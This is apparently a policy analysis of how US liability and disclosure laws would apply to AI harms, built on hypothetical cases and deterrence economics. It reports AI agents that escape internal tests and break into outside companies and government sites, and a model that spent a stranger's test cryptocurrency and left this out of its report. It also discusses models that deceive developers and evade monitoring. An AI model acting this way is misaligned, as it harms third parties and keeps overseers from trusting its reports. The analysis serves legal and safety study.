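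It is unclear whether the CLAIM Act draft would apply, since the man made the pathogen himself. The families would have a stronger claim under it if he had told an AI agent to order the materials and the agent had gotten past a supplier's checks.

Under SB 1047, California's attorney general could have asked a court before the attack to stop the model's release or use, if officials had learned that it could give such help and that its safeguards were poor. The state would have had to prove an unreasonable risk, but not that any particular person intended to exploit it. After the deaths, the attorney general could have sought uncapped damages and a penalty. If the computing power used to train the model cost $1 billion, the penalty for a first violation could have been up to $100 million. For a penalty based on the deaths, the state would have had to show that the violation caused them, so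 it would have faced the same difficulties as the families.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act treat the attack as a catastrophe because it killed more than 50 people. The developer must report it to both states, but the deadlines may start late, since the developer may not know its chatbot was involved until the police find the man's account. Each state's attorney general can seek a fine if the developer fails to report or has broken its own safety framework. For example, if the framework promised to filter questions about biological weapons and the developer had switched the filter off, the state could win without proving that the filter would have stopped him. The maximum fine for one violation in California is $1 million, which works out to $5,000 per death, and none of it goes to the families. A developer that followed its framework and reported on time has committed no violation and can't be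 fined.

A foiled attack seems not to count as a critical safety incident under either statute. Suppose the company notices the man's questions, closes his account and calls the police, who arrest him before he finishes. Nobody has been harmed and the model has not deceived its developer, so the event fits none of the four kinds of incident in either statute, and the state might never receive a report of it.

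### AI agents that break out of an internal test

The third case resembles events of 2026, including the July attack on Hugging Face. The company announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI reported on July 21 that the agents responsible were its own, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 700 agents carried out the attack.

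More incidents came to light in September. Nolan (2026) reported in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* that outside researchers had found attacks OpenAI had not disclosed. Hensley (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets*, listed four episodes from May and June in which agents were gathering data for ordinary tasks, not taking part in security tests. In one, they obtained non-public files from Australia's Medicare statistics service, though the authorities found no evidence that they had reached patients' records. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had accessed data from some U.S. government websites, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the company had paused training again after another escape in September.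 By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

Suppose AI agents that a developer is testing internally break into several companies, which lose $20 million to investigations, repairs and interrupted business. Nobody is injured. The developer never told the agents to break in and has not released the model, and the companies have no contract with the developer.

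Harm from an internal test is easy to trace once the developer admits that the agents were its own. Eastland points out that a model's behavior depends on both its developer and its user, but in an internal test the developer is also the user, so there is no separate user to blame.

The companies still could not sue under the AI LEAD Act, which gives that right only to individuals and officials. An individual who lost money might try to sue, such as a freelancer who was paid late because the agents had disabled a payroll firm. However, a claim over this model's design would be doubtful because the model had never been sold or distributed. If some of the agents ran on a model already on the market, the freelancer could base a claim on those agents, but would have to show which agents did the damage. With hundreds acting together, only the developer's records could establish that.

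In an ordinary negligence suit, the companies would face the economic loss rule, which often bars recovery of purely financial losses without an injury or property damage. The California Supreme Court applied the rule in 2019 to local businesses that had lost income after a large gas leak near Los Angeles. Companies whose files the agents destroyed could argue that the destruction was property damage. Those that mainly paid for investigators would have a weaker claim.

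The CLAIM Act draft fits this case best because it concerns third parties harmed by agents. If it protects companies and applies to agents still being tested, the affected companies could win by proving the intrusion and the resulting loss, without showing that the developer was careless. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would also reject the defense that a model "acted on its own," but it would not help here because its strict liability covers only catastrophic harm.

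SB 1047 could have reached the intrusions even though the $20 million loss is far below its threshold for critical harm. The attorney general would have had to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and that this failure led to property damage, theft or an imminent threat to the public. The developer would argue that a $20 million loss is poor evidence of a possible catastrophe. The state would respond that agents able to break into a payroll firm might also break into a hospital or a power company. If the state won, the penalty could again be as high as $100 million, five times the companies' loss, but the money would go to a state fund rather than to the companies.

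The loss is only 2 percent of the $1 billion threshold in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Damage from many intrusions can't necessarily be added together to reach the threshold, because the statutes require a single incident. If 100 organizations each lost $12 million, the total would be $1.2 billion. That might qualify if the losses came from a coordinated attack on one weekend, but probably not if they came from separate episodes in May, June and September. The statutes also count only property damage, so the cost of lawyers and investigators might not count.

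That leaves deception as the only likely reason to report. The exception for tests designed to elicit deception would not cover the episodes Hensley describes, because the agents were doing ordinary work. But an episode is reportable on this ground only if the model deceives its developer. An agent that tricks an outside website into letting it in deceives the website's owner, so the developer would not have to report it unless the agent also hid what it did from the developer's monitoring.

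If the intrusion qualified and OpenAI first learned of its role on July 16, the day of Hugging Face's announcement, New York's 72-hour deadline would have expired on July 19, two days before OpenAI's public statement. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on July 31. In the Australian case, officials complained that OpenAI took about three months to notify them. *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) describes another delay. Either delay could have violated SB 53 only if the event was a critical safety incident. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, a federal AI task force told companies to disclose incidents involving their models "immediately," Eastland reports. No statute backed the demand, and the task force did not specify the consequences for companies that refused.

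The state attorney general could also check whether the developer had broken a commitment in its framework. If the framework said that the developer would test dangerous agents only on isolated computers, and the developer tested them elsewhere, the state could seek up to $1 million without proving any loss, but the companies would again receive nothing.

### A model that deceives its developer before any harm

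In the fourth case, a developer discovers that its model has misled it, but nobody has been hurt. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a minor example, in which an OpenAI model that lacked funds for a coding task spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report. Test cryptocurrency is normally worthless because programmers use it only to try out software.

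Nobody could sue over the deception itself under the AI LEAD Act, and the CLAIM Act draft also concerns people who have already been harmed. People generally cannot sue over near misses under liability law. Haykel recounts that in 2021 an Amazon Alexa device suggested a dangerous trick with an electrical outlet to a child in Colorado, whose mother overheard. Amazon quickly changed the software after the press reported the incident. The mother had no injury to sue over, although her child might have been very seriously hurt if she had been less attentive.

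SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover deception that causes no harm, but only if the model was evading the developer's controls or monitoring and the risk of catastrophe is materially greater. The omission about the wallet might be deceptive, but on its own it is weak evidence of a risk to 50 lives. A model that repeatedly concealed its access to outside computers would be a much clearer case.

Not every false statement is deceptive. Haykel describes a customer-service chatbot at the software company Cursor that invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device. The chatbot misled customers by mistake and was not trying to avoid supervision. Distinguishing error from deception may require the developer's records of what the model did and how it reasoned, and the developer is the first to judge those records.

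To fine a developer for not reporting, the state would have to prove that the developer had discovered the deception and that the resulting risk was serious enough to require a report. A developer that reports on time can keep using the model unless it promised in its own framework to suspend it, and neither statute lets officials order the developer to stop using it.

SB 1047 would have given them that power and imposed its own 72-hour reporting rule. If the developer had kept using the model for its own work, the attorney general could have asked a court to intervene before anyone was hurt. The attorney general would have had to prove, using tests and expert opinion, that an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, and a judge might have hesitated to shut down a valuable system based on a prediction. Civil penalties would also have required an imminent threat.

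### The four cases compared

| Measure | Teenager harmed by a chatbot | Pathogen kills 200 people | Agents under test cause $20 million of loss | Model deceives its developer; no harm yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Family and attorneys general can seek damages and a court order | Families and attorneys general can seek damages if they prove a defect and causation | Companies cannot sue; individuals' claims are doubtful because the model is unreleased | No claim |
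| CLAIM Act draft | Probably no claim, because he is the user | Doubtful unless an agent did the harm | Damages without proof of carelessness, if it covers companies and unreleased agents | Probably no claim |
| SB 1047 | No claim | Attorney general can seek a court order beforehand; damages and penalties afterward | Attorney general can seek penalties if a lack of reasonable care caused the damage | Report within 72 hours if critical risk rose; court order if the risk is unreasonable |
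| SB 53 | No claim | Report within 15 days; fine of up to $1 million per violation for not reporting or breaking the framework | Report only if the agents deceived the developer and catastrophic risk rose; fine for breaking the framework | Report within 15 days if catastrophic risk rose materially; fine for not reporting |
| RAISE Act | No claim | Report within 72 hours; fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Same test as SB 53, with New York's deadline and fines | Same test as SB 53, with New York's deadline and fines |

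## Could the threat of lawsuits prevent a catastrophe?

Damages cannot bring back people killed by a pathogen, so liability is useful against a catastrophe mainly if the prospect of paying makes developers more careful beforehand. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, examined when that is likely in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984). He compared liability with safety regulation on four points: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for all the harm it might do, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

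### Shavell's tests and frontier developers

Liability lets each company decide how careful to be, so it works best when companies understand their risks better than officials do. Frontier developers have that advantage because most of the technical expertise is inside the companies, as Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Former employees of the leading laboratories founded many of the independent groups that test models for dangerous capabilities, and those groups need the laboratories' cooperation to get access to the models.

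A company can know more than an official and still not know enough to prevent a catastrophe, though. Ramakrishnan adds that the ways a model might subvert human control, or help someone build a biological weapon, are still poorly understood. A company convinced that the danger is imaginary will also spend nothing on preventing it, whatever damages it might owe. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer that Ramakrishnan wrote with Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, had warned that some developers might discount serious risks because of idiosyncratic views. The primer's key findings appear in the blog post *AI Liability* (2024).

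The threat of lawsuits has limited power to prevent a catastrophe because a company can lose no more than everything it has. Damages beyond that point add no deterrence. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it could not pay what a court would award, and a large enough catastrophe would make almost any company judgment-proof.

A developer may also avoid being sued. The families in the pathogen case might never learn which model the man used, especially if he had downloaded it. Ramakrishnan points out that requiring proof of causation therefore favors publishing a dangerous model's weights, the riskier way to release it, because the developer then has no logs that could be used against it.

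People often argue for liability because it is cheaper to run than regulation, since courts act only after someone is hurt, whereas inspectors have to visit every factory. But the saving is much smaller with a handful of frontier developers than with thousands of heater makers. A catastrophe would also be expensive to litigate, as the RAND primer predicts suits in many states, each with its own tort law.

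Shavell concluded that liability is appropriate for ordinary accidents, but that serious hazards to health or the environment also call for direct regulation. By his criteria, a frontier model that could help start an epidemic fits the second category better than the first.

### What a precaution is worth to a company that cannot pay

Shavell put the problem into a formula in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A company chooses its spending on care, x, to make this total as small as possible:

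x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here x is what the company spends on care, and p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises. The harm from an accident is h, the company's assets are y, and q is the chance that the company is held liable for the harm. If it is held liable, it pays the smaller of h and y, since it cannot pay more than it owns. Society would want it to minimize x + p(x) × h instead. The two totals match only if the company is certain to face a successful suit and can pay in full.

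Suppose that a $300 million precaution would cut the chance of a $1 trillion loss from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. To society it is worth

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion,

more than three times its cost. A developer that can pay only $100 billion sees a benefit of

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million,

so it declines. It would break even on the precaution if it could pay $300 billion, because 0.001 × $300 billion is $300 million.

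Now suppose there is only a 30 percent chance that a court would hold the developer liable, perhaps because the victims could not prove which model was involved. Every benefit would shrink to 30 percent of what it was, and the developer would need $1 trillion in wealth to break even on the precaution. Any wealth beyond that would make no difference, because damages would not exceed the loss. If the chance of liability fell to 25 percent, even the richest company in the world would decline to take the precaution.

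| Developer can pay | Value of the precaution if liability is certain | Value if the chance of liability is 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $100 million | $30 million |
| $300 billion | $300 million | $90 million |
| $1 trillion or more | $1 billion | $300 million |

Funding rounds in early 2026 valued Anthropic at $380 billion and OpenAI at more than $700 billion, and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, was worth several trillion. At those values, all three would pay for the precaution if they were certain to be liable. If the chance of liability were 30 percent, Anthropic and OpenAI would decline and Alphabet would break even. For the largest developers, the chance of escaping liability may now weaken deterrence more than a shortage of money does. Both problems weaken deterrence for a startup with a powerful model and $5 billion.

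A company's valuation is a better measure of what its owners could lose than of what victims could collect. Most of it reflects the future profits investors expect, and few people would buy shares in a company that had just caused a catastrophe. The fear of losing a $700 billion company could make its owners careful, even if victims recovered only a fraction of that amount.

Customers and regulators could also ruin a developer without a verdict. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that companies fear a lawsuit's damage to their reputation more than the payment. In the formula, this damage works like a higher q, because the company may lose its business even if no court finds it liable. It does not help with y, since a company can lose its business only once.

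### Would strict liability deter more than negligence?

The calculation above assumes strict liability, under which a developer held responsible pays regardless of how careful it was. Liability under existing law mostly depends on negligence. Lawfare explains that a developer already owes reasonable care to everyone its work foreseeably endangers, including bystanders who have no contract with it. Software companies disclaim liability in their terms of service, and *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that these disclaimers have survived, although courts threw out similar ones for physical products.

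The RAND primer finds that careless developers face a considerable risk of liability under these rules. Courts give weight to industry custom, so once most companies have adopted a safeguard, the others become easier to sue for lacking it. Liability for misuse is harder to predict. Most courts hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling someone else's foreseeable wrongdoing, but according to the primer, states are likely to disagree about what was foreseeable, as they do in gun cases.

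The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks that negligence is too weak. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger, where the law makes people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. To win a negligence suit, a plaintiff must show that the defendant failed to take a precaution it should have taken. Weil argues that no such precaution will exist for some AI failures, because they will come from behavior that current science can neither predict nor prevent. Strict liability would still make the developer pay, which gives it a reason to hold back a model that no known safeguard makes safe.

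Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find that releasing a model was itself negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by claiming that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. A developer that made this claim would be admitting that it released a model it could not control, and might face punitive damages.

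His main objection to strict liability concerns companies near bankruptcy. A developer with less than $1 trillion might have two ways to release a model. One carries a 1 percent risk of a $1 trillion loss. The other is more profitable but carries a 1 percent risk of a $5 trillion loss. Under strict liability, either accident would bankrupt the developer, so it would choose the more profitable release. Under negligence, the safer release would improve its chance of persuading a jury that it was careful, and so of surviving.

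The same effect appears in the $300 million example. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the $100 billion developer only $100 million, because it still has to pay if the remaining 0.9 percent risk comes true. If the precaution counts as reasonable care, negligence lets the developer escape liability altogether by taking it. That saves

0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion,

and the developer accepts.

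The advantage can disappear when the company is small compared with the harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion that might cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety programs. He writes that negligence provides a significant incentive to choose the two better ones. His figures support this for the advanced program but not for the comprehensive one:

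| Safety program | Cost | Remaining risk | Cost plus expected payment under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1 percent | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5 percent | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1 percent | $205 million |

Strict liability leads the developer to choose the basic program. Negligence leads it to choose the advanced program if a jury would accept that as reasonable care, because the developer then spends $50 million and owes no damages. But Learned Hand's formula requires the comprehensive program, since moving up from the advanced one costs another $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm. A developer that expects the court to apply the formula correctly will choose the basic program, because full compliance costs it $200 million, while the basic program and the risk of bankruptcy together cost it $60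 million. In this example, a lenient jury would therefore produce more safety than one that applied the formula correctly.

Strict liability also ignores benefits that a developer cannot charge for. A published model that finds software flaws may help defenders more than it helps attackers. Under strict liability, its developer would pay for the attacks the model aided and get no credit for the ones it prevented, whereas a court deciding a negligence case could weigh both. This argument against strict liability is good when applied to cyber tools, but much weaker for detailed help with pathogens, which would benefit few people other than attackers and specialists.

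Some of Ramakrishnan's objections apply to every kind of liability. If a company tests for a danger and finds it, a future plaintiff can use the results as evidence, including evidence that the company knew. A self-interested company may therefore prefer not to test. This incentive is especially harmful in AI because the public depends on developers to discover what their models can do. A developer that has already caused a disaster may also engage in what economists call gambling for resurrection, rushing into something riskier before the case is decided in the hope of earning enough to survive the judgment.

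RAND later asked 24 American experts to rate 11 kinds of legal and policy measures against catastrophic AI harm, and they were not optimistic about most of them (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*). The two they found most promising were voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages finding and disclosing risks. The panel was small and gave its answers in early 2025, before AI agents had broken out of their test environments.

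### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been far worse, courts add punitive damages for the catastrophe that did not happen.

The amount depends on how much more likely the near miss was. Suppose that the developer in the running example has a 50 percent chance of an incident like the one in which escaped agents cost several companies $20 million, and a 1 percent chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe. The punitive damages for one near miss would be

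(0.01 / 0.50) × $1 trillion = $20 billion.

A developer with $100 billion can pay a $20 billion award. If the $300 million precaution cuts both risks by a tenth, the chance of a near miss falls from 50 to 45 percent, and the developer's expected liability falls by 0.05 × $20 billion = $1 billion, which equals the precaution's value to society. If only some near misses led to a successful suit, a court could raise the award to compensate.

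Near misses have already happened. LawAI (2026) reports that in the weeks before August 24, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain AI agents. But to set damages, a judge would have to estimate the chance that such a failure could have become a catastrophe. If one expert says 1 percent and another says 0.01 percent, the damages in the example are either $20 billion or $200 million, and the judge has no record of past catastrophes to help decide between them.

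American law also makes awards of this size hard to win. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil identifies two obstacles: plaintiffs must prove negligence, and the law restricts punitive damages. Most states allow punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or similar misconduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the actual damages would be constitutional. With $20 million of actual damages, that would limit the punitive award to about $180 million, and the precaution would save the developer only about $10 million.

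One precedent supports Weil's argument. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did. However, in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for injuries to people outside the case, who would include nearly everyone a hypothetical catastrophe might have killed.

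In an online exchange about the proposal, Weil also conceded that companies might eliminate the near misses without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. For example, a developer could block its agents from the outside websites they have broken into before, without reducing the agents' tendency to evade controls. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways to reduce the smaller harm would also reduce the larger one. This limit is sensible, but it requires the court to decide another uncertain question.

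The proposal would also give companies a stronger incentive to keep quiet. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted that the escaped agents were its own. A company that could lose $20 billion by making such an admission might wait for somebody else to find out.

### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

Another way to deal with companies that cannot pay is to make them buy insurance. Weil's framework would require more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). The developer would then pay for the risk through its premiums before anything went wrong.

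Shavell tested this reasoning in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) with the example of a person who has $100,000 and a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the person's expected payment is only $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of coverage, a fair premium is $5,000, which is closer to the $10,000 of expected harm. If the insurer can see how careful the person is, cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point lowers the premium by $500, whereas an uninsured person would gain only $100.

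The result can reverse when the insurer cannot observe how careful its customers are. It then charges careful and careless customers the same, and they have less reason to be careful because the insurer pays for accidents. The premium slightly weakens their incentive further, because someone who has spent $10,000 on it has only $90,000 left to lose. Shavell found that in this case it may be better to require companies to own a minimum amount of assets, though this can exclude a company whose work would do more good than harm.

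Compulsory insurance for AI therefore depends on whether insurers can judge a developer's precautions. They could assess its computer security and its protection of model weights fairly well, because they already do similar work for other companies. Judging whether a new model might deceive its developer is much harder. Insurers would have to hire from the same small group of experts as the developers do, and they have no history of losses from which to calculate a premium.

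Insurers could not cover the whole loss either. The world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had about $700 billion of capital at the end of 2024, and a $1 trillion catastrophe would exhaust it. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) described growing opportunities for insurers in AI agents and cybersecurity, and recommended strict liability for some AI harms. But in late 2025 several large American insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from business policies, and from January 2026 the data company Verisk offered standard wording that removes generative AI from general liability coverage. Such exclusions leave AI companies and their customers bearing more of the risk, which may make some of them more careful but leaves less money to compensate victims.

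Congress faced a similar shortage of insurance in the 1950s, when private companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors that no insurer would fully cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited their liability. Under the current version of the law, an operator buys about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The two layers total about $16 billion, which is the most the industry can be made to pay. Congress has promised to consider further compensation for victims, but has not set an amount. After a serious accident, operators must give up most of their legal defenses, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

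The shared layer also makes each reactor operator lose money if another is careless. With about 95 reactors, each contribution is modest. Five frontier developers would each have to contribute $3.2 billion to raise $16 billion. They could afford that, and it would give them a reason to watch one another.

A $16 billion limit is a weak deterrent, though. A developer would value the precaution in the running example at 0.001 × $16 billion = $16 million, even less than without the limit. A weak deterrent is acceptable in the nuclear industry because its safety does not depend on lawsuits. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects every reactor and can shut any of them down.

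### A strict liability bill for catastrophes

*AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's model state bill, would declare frontier AI development an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. It sets out the strict liability that the families in the pathogen case could have used, and it neither caps liability nor requires insurance.

The bill counts as catastrophic:

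- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness in at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage.

Losses from separate incidents can be added together if they fall within twelve months, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act count each incident separately. The deaths can also come from the "cumulative operation" of one developer's models. If courts found that a company's chatbots had caused 100 suicides in a year, the company would be strictly liable for all of them. It would not be strictly liable for 99, so the first families to sue might not know which rule applied to them until more people had died.

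The bill extends liability to every frontier developer that contributed to the model, and a victim can collect the full amount from any one of them. If a small company fine-tunes a large company's model, victims can sue the large one, which reduces the judgment-proof problem. A developer that publishes a model's weights is liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes from any copy or modified version. This weakens the reward for open release that Ramakrishnan describes, but victims would still have to show which model caused the harm. Deployers, users, cloud providers and universities are exempt unless they belong to the same corporate group as the developer.

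In its summary of the bill, the Future of Life Institute argues that strict liability gives developers "a powerful incentive to make their models safe before release." Strict liability would strengthen that incentive by making liability more likely. If removing the need to prove fault raised the chance of liability from 30 to 60 percent, a developer would need $500 billion in assets and coverage, instead of $1 trillion, to break even on the $300 million precaution. But the bill doesn't require poorer developers to acquire more assets or coverage, so one with $100 billion would still decline the precaution.

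The attorney general could seek injunctions and penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit on penalties when critical infrastructure is disrupted. But the central section only assigns liability for harm and forbids no conduct, so it is hard to see what a developer could violate before a catastrophe. A companion proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), addresses smaller harms by applying state product liability law to AI models.

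### What lawsuits have changed so far

No one has yet sued over an AI catastrophe, so the evidence on deterrence comes from suits over individual deaths and injuries. In one of the first, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her fourteen-year-old son, who had talked at length with a Character.AI chatbot, killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claim to proceed and declined, at that early stage, to accept the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words.

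In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families. A settlement compensates the family but sets no legal precedent, and in this case no jury decided whether the design was defective or whether it caused the boy's death. No appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning either. The RAND primer had predicted that developers and their insurers would often prefer a costly settlement to the risk of a verdict.

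Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025, after he died by suicide at sixteen. According to Ramakrishnan, they allege in *Raine v. OpenAI* that the company moved up the launch of its GPT-4o model to beat Google by a day. They also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled safety staff who wanted more time. OpenAI answered in November 2025 that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for its effects on users' mental health, and had taken reasonable steps to protect users. Other families filed similar complaints that fall and winter, including one over a killing.

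States have begun to sue as well. In January 2026 Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies, alleging that its chatbots endangered children. Such cases rest largely on consumer-protection law, which allows a state to challenge misleading safety claims without proving that a chatbot caused a particular child's death.

The companies did change their products. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued. That November, Character.AI barred users under eighteen from open-ended conversations with its chatbots, a considerable sacrifice for a company popular with teenagers.

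It is hard to tell how much of this the lawsuits caused. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, and bereaved parents testified before the Senate. California enacted its companion chatbot law in October. The lawsuits helped cause some of that pressure by putting the boys' conversations on the public record, but a company facing all of it at once might have acted even if no one had sued.

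Some of the benefit could extend to larger risks. If a complaint exposes a rushed launch and the company gives its safety staff more time before the next one, the staff may also catch a model that is too helpful with pathogens. A system that monitors conversations for signs of suicide can share much of its technology with one that looks for weapons. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that private lawyers' investigations have helped start car safety recalls. AI suits could reveal hidden dangers in the same way.

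The chatbot cases, however, are close to the best conditions for liability under Shavell's formula. The families have records of the conversations, so the chance of a successful suit is fairly high. The damages are large for a family but small for OpenAI, so the company can pay them in full if it loses. The harm also recurs, which lets a company learn from one case and install a safeguard before the next. Even so, the parental controls and the age limit came after children had died. A developer whose model helped cause an epidemic could also install a better filter afterward, but most of the harm would already have been done.

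## Could published safety plans and fines prevent a catastrophe?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply even if no one has died, but the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is tiny for a frontier developer. Supporters of the two laws therefore rely less on the fines than on what staff, rivals, researchers and officials can do with the information developers must disclose.

### The case for disclosure

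When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he commissioned the fullest statement of that case, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, led the working group that wrote it. The group took no side on any bill, but three weeks after the report, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow its advice, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

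Their argument starts from the fact that developers know far more about their models than officials do and publish little of what they know. They cite a 2024 index that scored 14 developers on public transparency. The average score was 47 percent for information about risks, 31 percent for how developers reduce them, and 15 percent for the effects of models already in use. An official writing a safety standard would have had to start from this limited public information.

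The standard might also have been wrong. Bommasani and colleagues described the methods for testing AI models as "nascent and ad hoc," and experts disagreed about whether capabilities would advance slowly or extremely fast. A rule adopted too early could require a useless test, but a legislature that waited for proof might not act until after a disaster. The working group proposed starting with rules that produce evidence. The American Enterprise Institute likewise calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for leaving room to experiment while the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behavior.

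Disclosure is also cheap. Companies already produce most of the information for their own use, so publishing it costs them little.

The working group cited the tobacco and oil industries as warnings. Researchers at ExxonMobil forecast global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company told the public that the science was uncertain. Cigarette makers knew from their own research that smoking was harmful and paid for campaigns to create doubt. These cases support a duty to disclose, but they also suggest that outsiders should not simply trust what a company says. The tobacco companies misled people for years after independent studies had linked smoking to cancer. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommended "trust but verify," with outside evaluators checking developers' claims.

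SB 53 relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they say. It requires no audits, and it does not protect independent researchers who probe models for dangers. Companies' terms of service often forbid such testing, and more than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for that protection in 2024.

### How a published plan could make a model safer

If a manager at Alder, the imaginary developer that promised to have independent biologists test each new model, wants to skip the test, a safety researcher who objects can now point to a public promise that the law requires the company to keep. Before SB 53, as Bommasani and colleagues noted, a company could ignore its own safety policy without breaking any law, and whistleblower rules often protect only people who report illegal acts.

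Published safety plans and fines help only if the person who notices a breach dares to report it. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed which employees qualify for protection. A technician who runs the servers may know that the biologists never logged in, but SB 53 would not protect someone in that job.

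People outside the company can also check whether it keeps its promises, if the promise is specific and the conduct is visible. For example, anyone with an account can check whether a chatbot refuses questions about nerve gas, but outsiders can't check whether the developer tested its agents on isolated computers.

Competition might do more to prevent a catastrophe. Bommasani and colleagues expected a "race to the top" once safety practices were public and verified, since a company that lagged would attract scrutiny. A developer with $30 billion in annual sales would lose $300 million if 1 percent of its business went to a safer rival. But this pressure depends on customers being willing to pay for safety, and most of the people killed by an engineered pathogen would not be customers. A law firm choosing a chatbot to summarize contracts has little reason to pay more to protect strangers.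 Companies can also learn from published plans how little their rivals have promised, and may be tempted to promise no more themselves.

Disclosure works most slowly when it works through new legislation. Developers report incidents, officials learn what goes wrong, and lawmakers write better rules. This requires fairly detailed reports of near misses while there is still time to act. Aviation has such a system, in which NASA collects confidential safety reports for the Federal Aviation Administration. The state AI statutes mostly require a report only after somebody has been hurt. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the think tank IAPS, adds that these reports can be little more than a summary.

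### What happened when water utilities had to publish

A drinking water rule provides some of the best evidence that disclosure can change behavior. Under 1996 amendments to the Safe Drinking Water Act, American utilities must give their customers a yearly report on contaminants and any violations of federal limits. Large utilities had to mail the report to every customer. In a 2008 study of 517 Massachusetts water systems, covering 1990 to 2003, the economists Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead found that the mailing requirement cut large utilities' violations by 30 to 44 percent, and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent.

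That is a large effect for the cost of postage, especially since few people can switch water companies. The pressure must have come from complaints, local politics or embarrassment. For AI, a much smaller effect would be worthwhile. If disclosure cut the risk of a catastrophe by a tenth, as the $300 million precaution in the running example does, it would also be worth $1 billion per developer.

The comparison is weak in an important way, though, because the government sets the limits and tests that water utilities report on, while a frontier developer chooses its own. The customers who read a utility's report also drink its water. Finally, violations of water standards are common enough that researchers could measure a decline, but they cannot count catastrophes that did not happen.

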